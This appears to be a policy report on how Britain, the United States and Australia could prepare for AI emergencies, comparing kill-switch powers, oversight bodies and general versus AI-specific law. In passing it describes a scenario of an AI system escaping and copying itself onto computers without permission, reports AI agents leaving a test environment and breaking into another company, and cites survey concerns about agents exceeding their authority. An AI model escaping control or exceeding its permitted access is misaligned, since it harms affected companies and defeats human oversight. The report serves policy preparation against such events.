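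The Bill was at report stage in the Lords in September, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. By late November the Lords had added the clause on AI agents and MPs had debated the Bill again, but it was not yet law at the time of that debate. Ministers have also promised a separate defence readiness Bill. Hargreaves told the Lords committee that this second Bill would partly resemble American defence production law, so it might eventually give Britain another way to direct industry. It is meant to prepare for war, so it is an uncertain basis for action in case C.

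### Whether vague emergencies invite abuse

A power broad enough to stop unforeseen AI systems could also be used against one that a minister dislikes. Data centres also hold hospital records, bank accounts, newspapers and private messages. A government could describe a wave of AI-written criticism before an election as an "operational emergency", or shut down a company that had refused it a contract. Sobel's proposal would allow action on "sufficient evidence that things will go wrong", which is useful in case C but easier to misuse than a test based on harm.

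American experience partly supports this objection. Presidents have kept the 1979 emergency over Iran in force for more than 45 years by renewing it. In 2019, President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall after Congress had refused him most of the money. Congress voted twice to end the emergency, and he vetoed both resolutions. Neither case involved AI, but they show how an executive can use an emergency to bypass the legislature.

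The British Bill has attracted similar criticism. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the October clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, a summary of the Lords debates, describes a concern that the Bill strengthens the executive more than those who scrutinise it. An inspection is much less drastic than a shutdown, but a company forced to reveal its models could still lose valuable secrets.

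A narrow trigger would answer much of the objection. Sobel's amendment covers AI systems that pose a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. A minister would have to judge that risk with little evidence. A factual test would be harder to stretch. The power would apply only when a developer's system is running on computers without the developer's permission and the developer cannot stop it. A newspaper's website or a rival's chatbot would not meet that test. The test would also exclude models that anyone may download, because the people running them have permission, so those models would need a different rule.

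The order could also normally be limited to identified accounts or copies of a model. It could cover a whole data centre only as a last resort, after the minister had considered which hospitals and other services depend on it. Part 2 lets ministers take property without compensation. A dedicated law could instead promise to pay innocent customers for their losses, which would give the Treasury a reason to object to a careless shutdown.

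Short expiry dates are a useful safeguard, and Part 2's seven-day limit is much stricter than the American one-year rule. For AI, the first order could be even shorter, perhaps 72 hours, since finding and deleting a few copies should not take a month. But a minister who can make the same order again every three days effectively has a permanent power, so a law could allow one renewal and require a vote in Parliament for any more.

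British judges can also strike down emergency regulations that go beyond the Act or breach human rights, and ministers must consider the need to keep the courts available for such challenges. But courts are often slow. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, about a year after President Trump first used it to impose them. A data centre's customers could not wait that long for a ruling. A better arrangement would let the minister act at once but require a judge to review the evidence within 48 hours, in private if necessary, and cancel the order if the evidence did not support it.

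## Who should be responsible: departments, independent bodies and parliaments

A minister who has to order a shutdown at the start of an emergency will depend on preparation that officials should have done years earlier. Someone has to identify the danger, fund the preparation and check that it was done. Governments have given these jobs to ordinary departments, central offices, independent advisers and parliamentary committees. These bodies differ in their duties, their freedom to criticise ministers, their budgets and their access to information.

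### Lead departments and their critics

Britain relies on lead departments. Paddy McGuinness, the deputy national security adviser from 2014 to 2018, defended them before the House of Lords National Resilience Committee (2026) on 9 July. Departments have the statutory powers and oversee the public bodies that would act, so a new agency would have to take over those powers or work through the departments. He also warned that a country that put all its crisis work in one place might be able to handle only one crisis at a time. He thought a major war would also need many departments acting at once, because civilian authorities would have to support the armed forces.

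The argument about powers does not help much in case C, because no department has a clear power to have an escaped AI system shut down. The argument against concentrating responsibility in one place applies to AI, because attackers using AI agents could hit hospitals, banks and power companies on the same day.

Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, told the same hearing that she had designed Britain's National Security Council partly because of faults in the lead department model. Departments would agree on a policy, and then the minister in charge would do something different and ignore the other departments' interests. MI5 once warned the Prime Minister that terrorism was likely to increase, and nothing happened, partly because the government had no easy way to deal with the warning. She still had no better model to offer, because the money belongs to the minister who is accountable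 for spending it.

Ed de Minckwitz, a former chief of staff to the Deputy Prime Minister, added that when one department owns a risk, others may stop worrying about how it could affect them. (He now works for a company that sells risk-management systems to government.) Separate budgets can make this worse. Suppose a £50 million programme would prevent, on average, £120 million in losses from blackouts caused by AI, but only £30 million of those losses fall within the energy department's responsibilities. The country would gain £70 million overall, but the energy department would record a £20 million loss if it counted only its own sector.

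In 2022 a joint parliamentary committee examined how well Britain's infrastructure could cope with climate change and found that no minister appeared to be taking responsibility for making it resilient, according to Building Design's *Damning report finds “extreme weakness” at heart of government*. Michael Ellis, a Cabinet Office minister, had refused to give evidence in person because he lacked a "command" of the subject.

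The Covid-19 Inquiry's report of July 2024 called the structures for emergency planning "labyrinthine in their complexity". It recommended abolishing the lead department model for emergencies that affect the whole country and putting the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them. The government has kept the model, but Roger Hargreaves of the Cabinet Office told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee that his department now co-owns catastrophic risks. This should prevent a repeat of 2020, when, according to de Minckwitz, one department suddenly felt that it had to run a national response. But when departments share a risk, each can end up waiting for the other to act, as the two laboratories at Pirbright did over their leaking drains.

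### A chief risk officer or a minister

A Lords committee proposed a government chief risk officer in 2021, and two of Britain's most senior civil servants objected. *Perm secs push back at proposals for government chief risk officer* (Dunton, 2022) reports that Alex Chisholm of the Cabinet Office thought the post could blur accountability and let department heads shift responsibility to someone else. Sir Chris Wormald of the health department thought the job would be too big.

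The way large banks manage risk offers an answer to Chisholm's objection. A trading desk remains responsible for its own losses, while the chief risk officer checks its estimates and can take concerns to the board. A government risk officer could likewise challenge a department's estimate of the danger from AI without taking over its work. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee renewed the call for an independent officer that March and complained that senior officials did not understand the benefits, according to Markson (2022), in *MPs renew call for government to create chief risk officer role*.

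The UK Government (2023) agreed with the principle but put off considering the post until after the Covid-19 Inquiry. In January 2023 a minister told the Lords that the government had chosen to strengthen lead departments rather than create a new body, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023). The government also appointed a head of resilience and revived a ministerial committee on resilience. Boris Johnson's government had disbanded the earlier committee in 2019, months before the pandemic, and a future Prime Minister could do the same.

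A new post would also need real authority. McGuinness said that as deputy national security adviser he had only three powers: he could call a meeting that people had to attend, get the Treasury to interfere with a department's money, and have the Prime Minister reprimand the minister in charge. All three depended on other people's authority, so a chief risk officer without the Prime Minister's support would achieve little.

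Witnesses disagreed about whether a dedicated minister would help. De Minckwitz wanted a named minister with enough time for the job. McGuinness replied that the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister in the Cabinet Office, had already been doing it, and that junior ministers cannot get the government to act without senior support. Dame Angela Eagle, the security minister, thought it odd to create a minister only for resilience when the threats overlap with crime, terrorism and foreign interference. Her brief covers several of these, but she had held it for only a month when she gave evidence.

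### What the Lords committee proposed

In its November report, *Are we ready?*, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee recommended a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience and a Chief Resilience Officer at the highest civil service rank. The committee wanted the minister in place within six months because current arrangements lack "seniority", according to LBC's *UK 'seriously underprepared' for emergencies and threats*. It set the same deadline for a national resilience strategy.

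The committee also recommended that the Prime Minister make an annual statement on resilience to Parliament. A peer said in September 2023 that the government had agreed to publish an annual statement (Parallel Parliament, 2023), so the new part is that the Prime Minister would deliver it. A Prime Minister who has to answer questions about unfinished work is more likely to ask about it beforehand. The statement would be more useful if it reported on the faults found in exercises. De Minckwitz wanted the government to publish these faults with a plan for fixing them.

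A proposed statutory duty to run stress tests could matter more for AI. McGuinness described CBEST, a scheme in which testers keep testing a British bank until they find the point where it fails. Testers could do something similar at an AI developer by hiding copies of a harmless program on its rented computers and adding more until its staff lost track. De Minckwitz pointed out that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as it stood in July, required companies to have plans but not to test them.

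In its summary, the committee applies the duty to public and private "companies, organisations and services", which could include AI developers. But the list of recommendations UK Parliament published is less clear, because it mentions regular stress tests separately from the statutory duties for essential businesses. If the tests are limited to those businesses, they might not cover the developer in case C.

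The committee also wants local resilience forums to have statutory status and steady funding. Hargreaves had told it that the government considered making the forums separate bodies when it prepared the 2004 Act, and that he feared councils and emergency services would pass their responsibilities on to them. A law could avoid this by giving the forums a budget and staff while leaving existing duties with the councils and emergency services. The government is trying a smaller change in five areas, which share £2.5 million. The Cabinet Office says each area has a Chief Resilience Officer.

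The summary describes AI as something that makes other threats worse. IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks* reports a warning that AI could increase the scale and complexity of cyberattacks, and The National includes "malicious AI activity" among the emergencies that could set off others. These descriptions fit cases A and B, but an unintended escape, as in case C, might not count as malicious.

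The government has responded only briefly. A Cabinet Office spokesperson thanked the committee for a report that "we will carefully review", according to London Loves Business' *Lords warn 'government appears complacent' over national security*. The government also pointed to its Be Ready publicity campaign and to Albiston Shadow, the home defence exercise planned for 2027. Governments normally reply to Lords committees within two months, so a full response would be expected by mid-January 2027.

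### An independent adviser

Both McGuinness and Neville-Jones praised Oliver Letwin, who had pushed hard for better preparation as a Cabinet minister. Neville-Jones cited him as an example of why the person in the job matters more than the design. Letwin himself concluded that a good minister was not enough, writing in 2022 that short-term political pressures and the way Whitehall works can "prevent serious efforts to improve our resilience". He called for a national resilience Act modelled on the Climate Change Act, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023).

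The Covid-19 Inquiry also recommended a permanent, independent statutory body for the whole United Kingdom. The body would advise governments on large emergencies, assess how well prepared they were and recommend what capabilities they needed. It would also consult voluntary organisations and public health directors about protecting vulnerable people. Because legislation takes time, the Inquiry wanted a non-statutory version running within 12 months.

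In January 2025 the government accepted the need for outside advice and challenge but did not agree to create the body. It has since relied on expert groups it appoints itself. In June 2026 a minister gave MPs two examples of improvements made in line with the Inquiry's report: a single Cabinet committee for resilience and the National Situation Centre, which brings together data during a crisis (Parallel Parliament's record of the debate). Neither provides independent advice, and the centre opened in 2021, three years before the Inquiry reported.

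The Climate Change Committee shows how an independent body could work. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, it recommends a limit on Britain's emissions for each five-year period, and the government proposes a limit to Parliament. The committee reports on progress every year, and the government must reply. Ministers can reject its advice, but they have to do so in public. In the 2023 Lords debate, one speaker wanted a resilience institute on this model to tell Parliament about the "reality or unreality" of ministers' claims.

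A resilience Act would be harder to write than a climate Act because preparedness has no single unit of measurement like a tonne of carbon dioxide. It could still set targets for particular capabilities. For case C, the target might be to trace and shut down every copy within six hours in a surprise test. An independent body could run the test and publish the result. Officials might then prepare only for the test, so the body would need to vary it.

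### Wales and Finland

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, created by a 2015 Act, advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner can review a body's decisions and make recommendations, and a body that rejects them must publish its reasons. In 2019 the Welsh First Minister cancelled a planned motorway near Newport that the commissioner had opposed. He gave cost and environmental damage as his reasons, so it is hard to tell how much difference the commissioner made. The commissioner could ask a Welsh health board whether it had considered AI-designed diseases but has no authority over an AI company.

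Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Its 17 members are all MPs, and they usually examine long-term questions instead of bills. The government sends parliament a report on the future in each electoral term, and the committee replies. In 2018 it published a study of 100 technologies that might transform society, many of which involved AI. The committee can raise a subject with politicians years before it becomes urgent, but it does not run exercises or buy equipment.

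Finland is known for good preparation and had a national stock of masks when Covid-19 arrived, though some were old. Its emergency supply agency, which has its own legal duties and money, was responsible for the stock. A country that copied only Finland's parliamentary committee would therefore be unlikely to end up with a similar stockpile. Eagle attributed Finland's close links between civilian and military planning to its long border with Russia.

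| Design | Mandate | Independence | Budget | Access to information | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead department | Own one risk | None from ministers | Competes with daily work | Good within its sector | Mixed; weak for Covid-19 |
| Chief risk officer | Challenge departments | Depends on the post | Small office | Good if the Prime Minister insists | Not tried across British government |
| Covid-19 Inquiry's proposed body | Advise and assess | Set by statute | Not settled | Would need a legal right | Not created |
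| Climate Change Committee | Advise on targets, report progress | Statutory, but ministers appoint and fund it | A few million pounds a year | Mostly public data and cooperation | Strong on advice, weaker on adaptation |
| Welsh commissioner | Advise and review public bodies | Statutory, but ministers appoint and fund the post | Small grant | Through reviews of public bodies | Influence hard to measure |
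| Finnish committee | Study the long term | Belongs to parliament | Part of parliament's budget | A parliamentary committee's rights | Early attention to technology |

### Whether independence improves preparation

The Climate Change Committee advises on both cutting emissions and adapting to a hotter climate. Britain met its first three emissions limits, which covered 2008 to 2022, although a recession and the decline of coal helped. On adaptation, which includes preparing for floods and heatwaves, the committee reported in 2025 that it could not rate delivery as good for any outcome it assessed. The committee was equally independent in both areas, but only emissions had binding numerical limits. This suggests that an adviser achieves more when the law sets a clear target to measure ministers against. However, this is only one comparison, and cutting emissions may simply have been easier.

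Economists at the International Monetary Fund found in 2018 that governments with independent fiscal councils, which check budget plans, tended to make more accurate and less optimistic forecasts. Independent bodies might also help with risk assessment, where departments may be tempted to be optimistic too. But the councils may not explain the better forecasts, since governments that already want honest forecasts may be more likely to create them. A wrong budget forecast also becomes obvious within a year or two, while a wrong estimate of the danger from AI might go unnoticed until a disaster.

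Some disasters show what can go wrong when a regulator is not independent. Before the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan's safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A Japanese parliamentary commission blamed the accident partly on collusion between the government, the regulators and the operator. The department that inspected the Pirbright laboratories also had a conflict of interest. But investigators study failures, so these cases do not show how often agencies with similar conflicts of interest did their job well.

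Independent experts can also be wrong. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University published an index of 195 countries' readiness for epidemics, which ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Both then had high death rates from Covid-19, though studies disagree about how well the index matched deaths after adjustment for age and undercounting. The Covid-19 Inquiry found groupthink among Britain's scientific advisers. An AI advisory body could also develop groupthink if its members all came from the same few companies or campaign groups.

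The evidence that independence improves preparation is weak. Very few countries have an independent body for preparedness, and large disasters are too rare for a good statistical comparison. The case for independence is stronger when the department responsible for a risk has a clear reason to play it down.

### Who owns AI risk today

In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has such a reason, because it both promotes the AI industry and keeps the government's AI risk register. Neville-Jones made a similar point about cybersecurity. She accepted that the department had a big job promoting science, technology and innovation, but doubted that it should design and monitor the safeguards. She would have given that work to the Cabinet Office, but advised against moving it at that stage because the plans were already well advanced.

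The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is part of the same department. Eagle told the Lords committee that the government was using the institute to deal with "the Anthropic AI threat", apparently meaning the American company's models that can find security flaws. The institute probably has more technical knowledge of AI than any other part of the British government. But it needs developers' cooperation to get access to unreleased models, and it cannot order a cloud company to shut anything down.

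The Cabinet Office can call other departments together and shares responsibility for catastrophic risks, so it would presumably take over if case C became serious. Before then, officials might disagree about whether an escaped system that had harmed nobody was catastrophic. The science department would know most about the system and the National Cyber Security Centre most about tracing it, while the police could investigate if they suspected a crime. Ministers could decide in advance, without a new law, who takes charge in the first hour.

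In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness described two checks on the department responsible for a risk, using a new pathogen as the example. Someone outside the department, with enough authority, would oversee its work, and independent experts accountable to Parliament would scrutinise both. For AI, the science department could be responsible for the risk, a Cabinet Office official could oversee its preparations, and outside experts could report to a parliamentary committee. The experts would need security clearance and a legal right to see test results, because otherwise they could check the government's work only against what companies had chosen to publish.

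In the United States, the 2022 law on global catastrophic risk gives Homeland Security and FEMA the clearest statutory duty. The technical expertise is at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models mainly under voluntary agreements with developers. The law does not require the centre to plan for an emergency.

President Trump added a third body on 4 October 2026, when he named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). Five days earlier, Trump and six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, and he had said he would name someone to oversee it. Trump announced the force without an Act of Congress, so he or a successor could end it without one.

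Clayton's position gives him access to intelligence about foreign attackers, which would help in cases A and B. His statutory powers cover intelligence agencies, not AI developers or cloud companies. The President could delegate other powers to him, but no existing power clearly fits a domestic version of case C. Homeland Security does not have to consult the Director of National Intelligence on catastrophic risk, so the force and FEMA could assess the same danger without comparing their work. The force will also need its own staff and budget to avoid ending up like the empty White House pandemic office.

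## A general catastrophic-risk statute or a law for AI

Legislators who want something more permanent than President Trump's Super Intelligence Force have two main options. A general catastrophic-risk statute would require the government to prepare for all kinds of extreme disasters, including those AI might cause. An AI law would put duties on the companies that build the most capable systems. Both options have supporters, though some critics want neither.

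### The case for a general statute

Rumtin Sepasspour, who had worked in the Australian prime minister's department, made the case for a general approach in a 2023 report for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank. According to GCRI's summary of the report, *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*, different catastrophes often need similar responses, so governments do better to prepare for them together. Sepasspour distinguishes overarching policy, which treats catastrophic risks as a set, for example through a single risk assessment, from cross-cutting policy, which covers something that affects several risks, such as infrastructure or health care. A rule that hospitals must be able to run for a month without mains electricity would be cross-cutting, because it would help after a solar storm, a war or the blackout in case B.

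Much of the danger from AI fits this argument. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes AI as worsening risks that governments already face, including cyberattacks and the spread of biological and nuclear weapons. Small Wars Journal (2026) recommends preparing for large cyberattacks with measures useful in almost any emergency, such as first-aid training and local stockpiles, and cites Sweden and Taiwan as models. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* also lists general disaster preparedness among the ways to limit harm from an AI crisis.

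A general statute can also cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction might make very powerful bombs possible. The United States used such bombs six years later, and a law listing the hazards known in 1938 would have left them out.

Supporters also want somebody to be responsible for neglected risks. Two former members of Congress, Carson and Rogers (2022), made this argument for the US law on global catastrophic risk before it passed, in *Ignoring global catastrophic risk threatens American national security*. They pointed out that the health department prepared for pandemics and NASA tracked asteroids, each with its own priorities and budget. Nobody had assessed all the catastrophic risks together or written a plan for them.

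These arguments are good, but each proves less than it seems to. Different disasters have similar consequences mostly after the harm has begun, so the first argument supports food stocks and backup power but has little bearing on preventing an AI system from escaping. Most of the evidence for all-hazards planning also comes from ordinary disasters. GCRI describes Sepasspour's report as the first to apply the approach to global catastrophic risk, and the report's recommendations include more research. Finally, a broad statute lets officials consider an unexpected danger but doesn't require them to look for one.

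The Act made the Secretary of Homeland Security responsible for catastrophic risk but provided no budget for the work. Carson and Rogers valued the bill largely because it would have made the government review its plans for continuing to function after a catastrophe, but Congress removed that review before passing it.

### The case for an AI law

Supporters of AI-specific law argue that a statute binding only governments cannot change the decisions that matter most, because companies make them. A developer decides how to train a system, what to test it for and how to contain it, often before anyone outside the company knows the system exists.

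The MIRI article on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill makes the most demanding version of this case. Its author believes that artificial superintelligence would threaten everyone even before its developer started using it, so a government that waited for an emergency would be too late. The article values the bill's compulsory disclosures as a source of early knowledge and as a precedent for imposing burdens on AI development. The bill's evaluation programme could also consider nationalisation as a way to prevent or manage superintelligence. This goes well beyond preparedness and depends on premises that many experts reject. Anyone who accepts those premises may also find the bill too weak, since the article concedes that the bill alone would not prevent premature development.

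A more modest version of the argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. Greg Sadler, who runs the Australian charity Good Ancestors, compares making ordinary businesses responsible for flaws inside an AI model to telling drivers to install their own airbags, according to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). Carmakers can install airbags more cheaply and reliably than drivers can, and an AI model's developer is often the only one able to fix it.

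Companies could do this voluntarily, and several have promised specific precautions if their models reach dangerous capabilities. But Mengesha and colleagues, whose work is about government response, write that the thresholds for these precautions differ substantially between developers and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a developer has crossed one. They add that commercial pressure tends to overcome voluntary restraint. This is probably the best reason for a law on developers, because it holds even if every company intends to keep its promises.

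### A survey of Australian law

Good Ancestors has tried to measure how well existing law covers AI. In August 2025 it published the results of a survey of 64 experts in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law. They assessed five threats, whether the government's current measures were adequate for each, how likely each was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm might be. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Australian government, gives these figures:

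| Threat | Rated current measures inadequate | Thought moderate or worse harm likely | Expected at least significant harm if it occurred | Expected catastrophic harm if it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents that make errors or invent results | 78% | 71% | 48% | Not given |
| AI agents that exceed their authority | 80% | 47% | 43% | 9% |
| Misuse of models anyone can download | 86% | 52% | 67% | 17% |
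| Access to dangerous capabilities, such as weapons design | 84% | 33% | 77% | 42% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% | 54% |

"Likely" means at least a 55% chance. Moderate harm starts at about nine deaths or A$20 million in losses, significant harm at 41 deaths or A$200 million, and catastrophic harm at more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion. The experts considered loss of control the least likely of the five threats, but the most severe and the one Australia was least prepared for.

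Some of the results are less alarming than they look because the thresholds are low. One large fraud could reach the A$20 million threshold, so the 71% figure for unreliable agents is mostly a forecast of expensive mistakes, which ordinary regulators might be able to handle.

The sample is a bigger problem. Good Ancestors was already campaigning for stronger AI policy, and experts who shared its concerns may have been more willing to take part. If experts who thought the law inadequate were three times as likely to answer as those who did not, the true share who thought it inadequate for loss of control would be (93 ÷ 3) ÷ (93 ÷ 3 + 7), or about 82%. For unreliable agents, the share would fall from 78% to about 54%. Even with this strong bias, a large majority of experts would still think the law inadequate for loss of control, but they would be almost evenly split on unreliable agents.

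*AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025), an article on the survey, explains that the researchers applied the method of Britain's national risk assessment. They put the chance of harm from loss of control at 10–20% over five years and call it comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence. On the British scale, that likelihood would score 4 out of 5, the same as a pandemic. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 10–20% includes events that kill only ten people, whereas the British assessment estimates the likelihood of the worst plausible version of each risk. But if half of those events were catastrophic, the likelihood of a catastrophe would be 5–10%, which still scores 4. The match in consequences is much looser, because the top impact score covers everything above 1,000 deaths.

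The survey shows that officials could get a numerical estimate of the risk of losing control of AI by asking experts, but it does not show that the estimate would be reliable. A finding that current measures are inadequate also does not settle what kind of law would improve them, since adding AI to a general statute could fill some of the same gaps.

The Australian government did not adopt the AI Act that Good Ancestors wanted. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had argued that AI-specific regulation should be a "last resort". It reasoned that badly designed rules could slow innovation, and that privacy, consumer and anti-discrimination law already covered many harms, according to a University of Queensland article (2026). The article counters that few Australians trust AI developers, and that this could itself hold back the technology. Scimex's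 *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* reports that in December 2025 the government published a National AI Plan without the compulsory rules for high-risk AI it had earlier proposed. The plan relies on existing frameworks that "can apply to AI", according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre.

The Commission's argument works for a biased hiring tool or a misleading chatbot. It doesn't address The Strategist's main complaint that aviation and medical regulators can manage AI in their own fields but nobody is responsible for general-purpose models. For example, no privacy or consumer regulator is responsible for finding the escaped system in case C.

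### Critics who want neither

Some critics think that extreme AI risks are too speculative to justify either kind of law. Policy Horizons Canada's *Global existential risks* (2023), a page from the Canadian government's foresight office, said that advocates had made a strong case but that critics had raised strong doubts about some of the arguments. In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because forecasters have neither past cases nor a tested theory to base them on. Insurers, by contrast, can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of many similar houses, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from physics.

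Others worry that acting on such forecasts could hold back AI. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that an overly restrictive approach would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. Egan and colleagues, who quote him, agree that the United States should not base policies on speculative fears alone, but they still want the government to prepare.

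The argument about unreliable probabilities is strongest against laws that would stop a company from developing a product. It is weaker against keeping an officer on call, which costs little even if the emergency never comes. Part of case C also became less speculative in 2026, when OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into another company, though nobody died and the company regained control.

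A different group fears that preparedness will make dangerous development look acceptable. In the early 1980s, American critics of civil defence similarly argued that plans to evacuate cities made nuclear war seem survivable, and many local governments refused to take part. An AI company could cite a national emergency plan as a reason to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

Whether this outweighs the benefits depends on how well the preparation works. If preparation cuts the expected damage of a disaster by 20%, the country is better off unless preparation also raises the probability of the disaster by more than 25%, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If it cuts the damage by only 2%, an increase in probability of just over 2% cancels the benefit. The objection is therefore weak for case B, where backup power would save many lives, and much stronger for an uncontrollable AI system that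 no plan could do much about. It is also a reason to combine preparation with duties on developers, so that they do not treat a plan as a substitute for taking care.

The other fear is symbolic law, which lets politicians claim to have acted without changing anything. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which House Republicans introduced in November 2026, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a law is symbolic. It would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those involving AI. The board would have no power to regulate, and a majority of its members would have to vote for each investigation, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. America's air accident investigators cannot regulate airlines either, yet their reports have made flying much safer. One difference is that US law requires the Transportation Secretary to respond to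 their recommendations within 90 days. Requiring a board to publish its findings is more likely to have an effect if someone else has to respond to them.

### Where the two sides part

The two sides disagree most about how much can be done after an AI disaster begins. The 2026 capability pilot suggested that existing institutions could handle part of a biological or cyber emergency but much less of a loss-of-control one. If most AI disasters resemble cases A and B, a general statute deserves most of the effort. If they resemble case C, and the copies spread faster than officials can find them, the outcome depends almost entirely on the developer. Nobody has enough evidence to say which is more common, but a legislature doesn't have to guess, because it can both fund backup generators and regulate developers.

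They also disagree about whether a general duty attracts attention and money. For now, the evidence favours AI law. The 2022 Act came with no funding, while developers will pay for the offices that New York and Illinois are setting up. Reform of general disaster law is also slow. A House committee approved a large overhaul of FEMA in 2025, but the full House had not voted on it by mid-July 2026 (Davidson 2026, *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*). AI has plenty of attention after the summer's incidents, but attention faded quickly after Hurricane Katrina, and a narrow AI law could become as neglected as any other once news coverage declines.

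Another disagreement is whether legislators can define AI in a way that lasts. AAP's *Why Australian AI regulation could be a legal patchwork* quotes a critic of AI-specific rules who thinks legislators should regulate the new things AI makes possible, but for "any system doing them". The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July 2026, shows why this appeals. It would let Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a system is covered only if:

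- training it cost more than $100 million in computing
- an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year

The bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. But that attack began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

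The cost threshold would also weaken over time. Suppose a system costs $400 million to train today, and the cost of training an equally capable one halves every year. In two years, such a system would cost $100 million to train and would no longer be covered.

This problem affects duties on companies much more than duties on governments. A company that faces a fine needs to know exactly whether the law applies to it. If a statute only requires officials to study "advanced AI", nobody is worse off when they study one model too many. Legislators can therefore use a loose definition for the government's duties and keep the precise thresholds, which will need regular updates, for companies' duties.

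Finally, supporters have to consider what a legislature will pass. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Twenty-four American experts assessed 11 kinds of measure in early 2025. They thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. They rated voluntary standards and incentives to disclose risks as the most promising measures, and mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards as among the least promising.

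These judgements are now partly out of date. Illinois has since made audits compulsory, through a bill that its House passed with no votes against. The forecast about federal action still held in late November 2026, although many AI bills were before Congress. As introduced, one of them, the FRONTIER Act, would have blocked new state rules on reporting and audits. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast.

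Congress enacted the general statute of 2022 as a small part of the defence bill it passes every year. A short amendment to the statute could pass the same way, which may be easier than passing a complete AI law.

### Combining the two

Several supporters of one approach have also backed the other. Carson, who promoted the general statute in 2022, later became president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI rules. In its *Cyber Security Legislative Package*, Good Ancestors wanted a general Australian security package to cover AI. The Strategist's article suggests widening Australia's critical infrastructure law, which covers AI infrastructure only if it serves government or other critical infrastructure.

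China already partly combines the two approaches. It has a general emergency law and AI guidelines built on that law's four phases, and Zhang and colleagues have proposed adding compulsory safety policies for developers. In the United States, a bill that two House Democrats reintroduced in October 2026 would create an AI task force inside CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The task force would brief Congress twice a year, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force*. The bill mainly covers the security of AI systems, and the task force would assess and advise rather than respond to an AI system's escape.

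The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, sums up the remaining problem as "reporting is not response". It adds that the federal government has not planned for when an AI system becomes dangerously capable. An amendment to the US law on global catastrophic risk could address this in four clauses. The wording below is illustrative and does not come from a bill before Congress.

1. Every assessment of global catastrophic risk must cover advanced AI. It must include AI systems that their developers cannot stop, whether or not they have been released or have caused harm.
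2. The Secretary of Homeland Security must report to Congress on these risks every year, and within 60 days of any event notified under clause 3. The Secretary may give a range of expert estimates instead of one figure, and must publish an unclassified version.
3. A developer whose yearly spending on AI training exceeds an amount that the Secretary sets must give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation its safety-test results on request, including those for unreleased models. If it has reason to believe that one of its systems has entered, or is running on, computers without permission, it must notify CISA within 24 hours. A developer that breaks either duty owes up to $2 million a day.
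4. CISA must have an officer on call at all times. When it learns of such an event from any source, it must name a lead agency within two hours, warn those at risk in any country within 24 hours, and tell Congress within 30 days what it did. It must rehearse this every year with developers and cloud companies.

| Clause | Gap it closes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name AI | Officials may choose which emerging technologies to study closely | A thin chapter on AI would comply |
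| 2. Report yearly | The next report may not come until 2033 | Congress may ignore the report |
| 3. Share information | The Act places no duties on companies | Small, foreign and hidden developers |
| 4. Respond | Nobody has to act on a warning | CISA still cannot order a shutdown |

The first two clauses would cost little. The range of estimates in clause 2 would let officials report disagreement, and the 60-day rule would stop them from waiting for the next annual report after a serious event.

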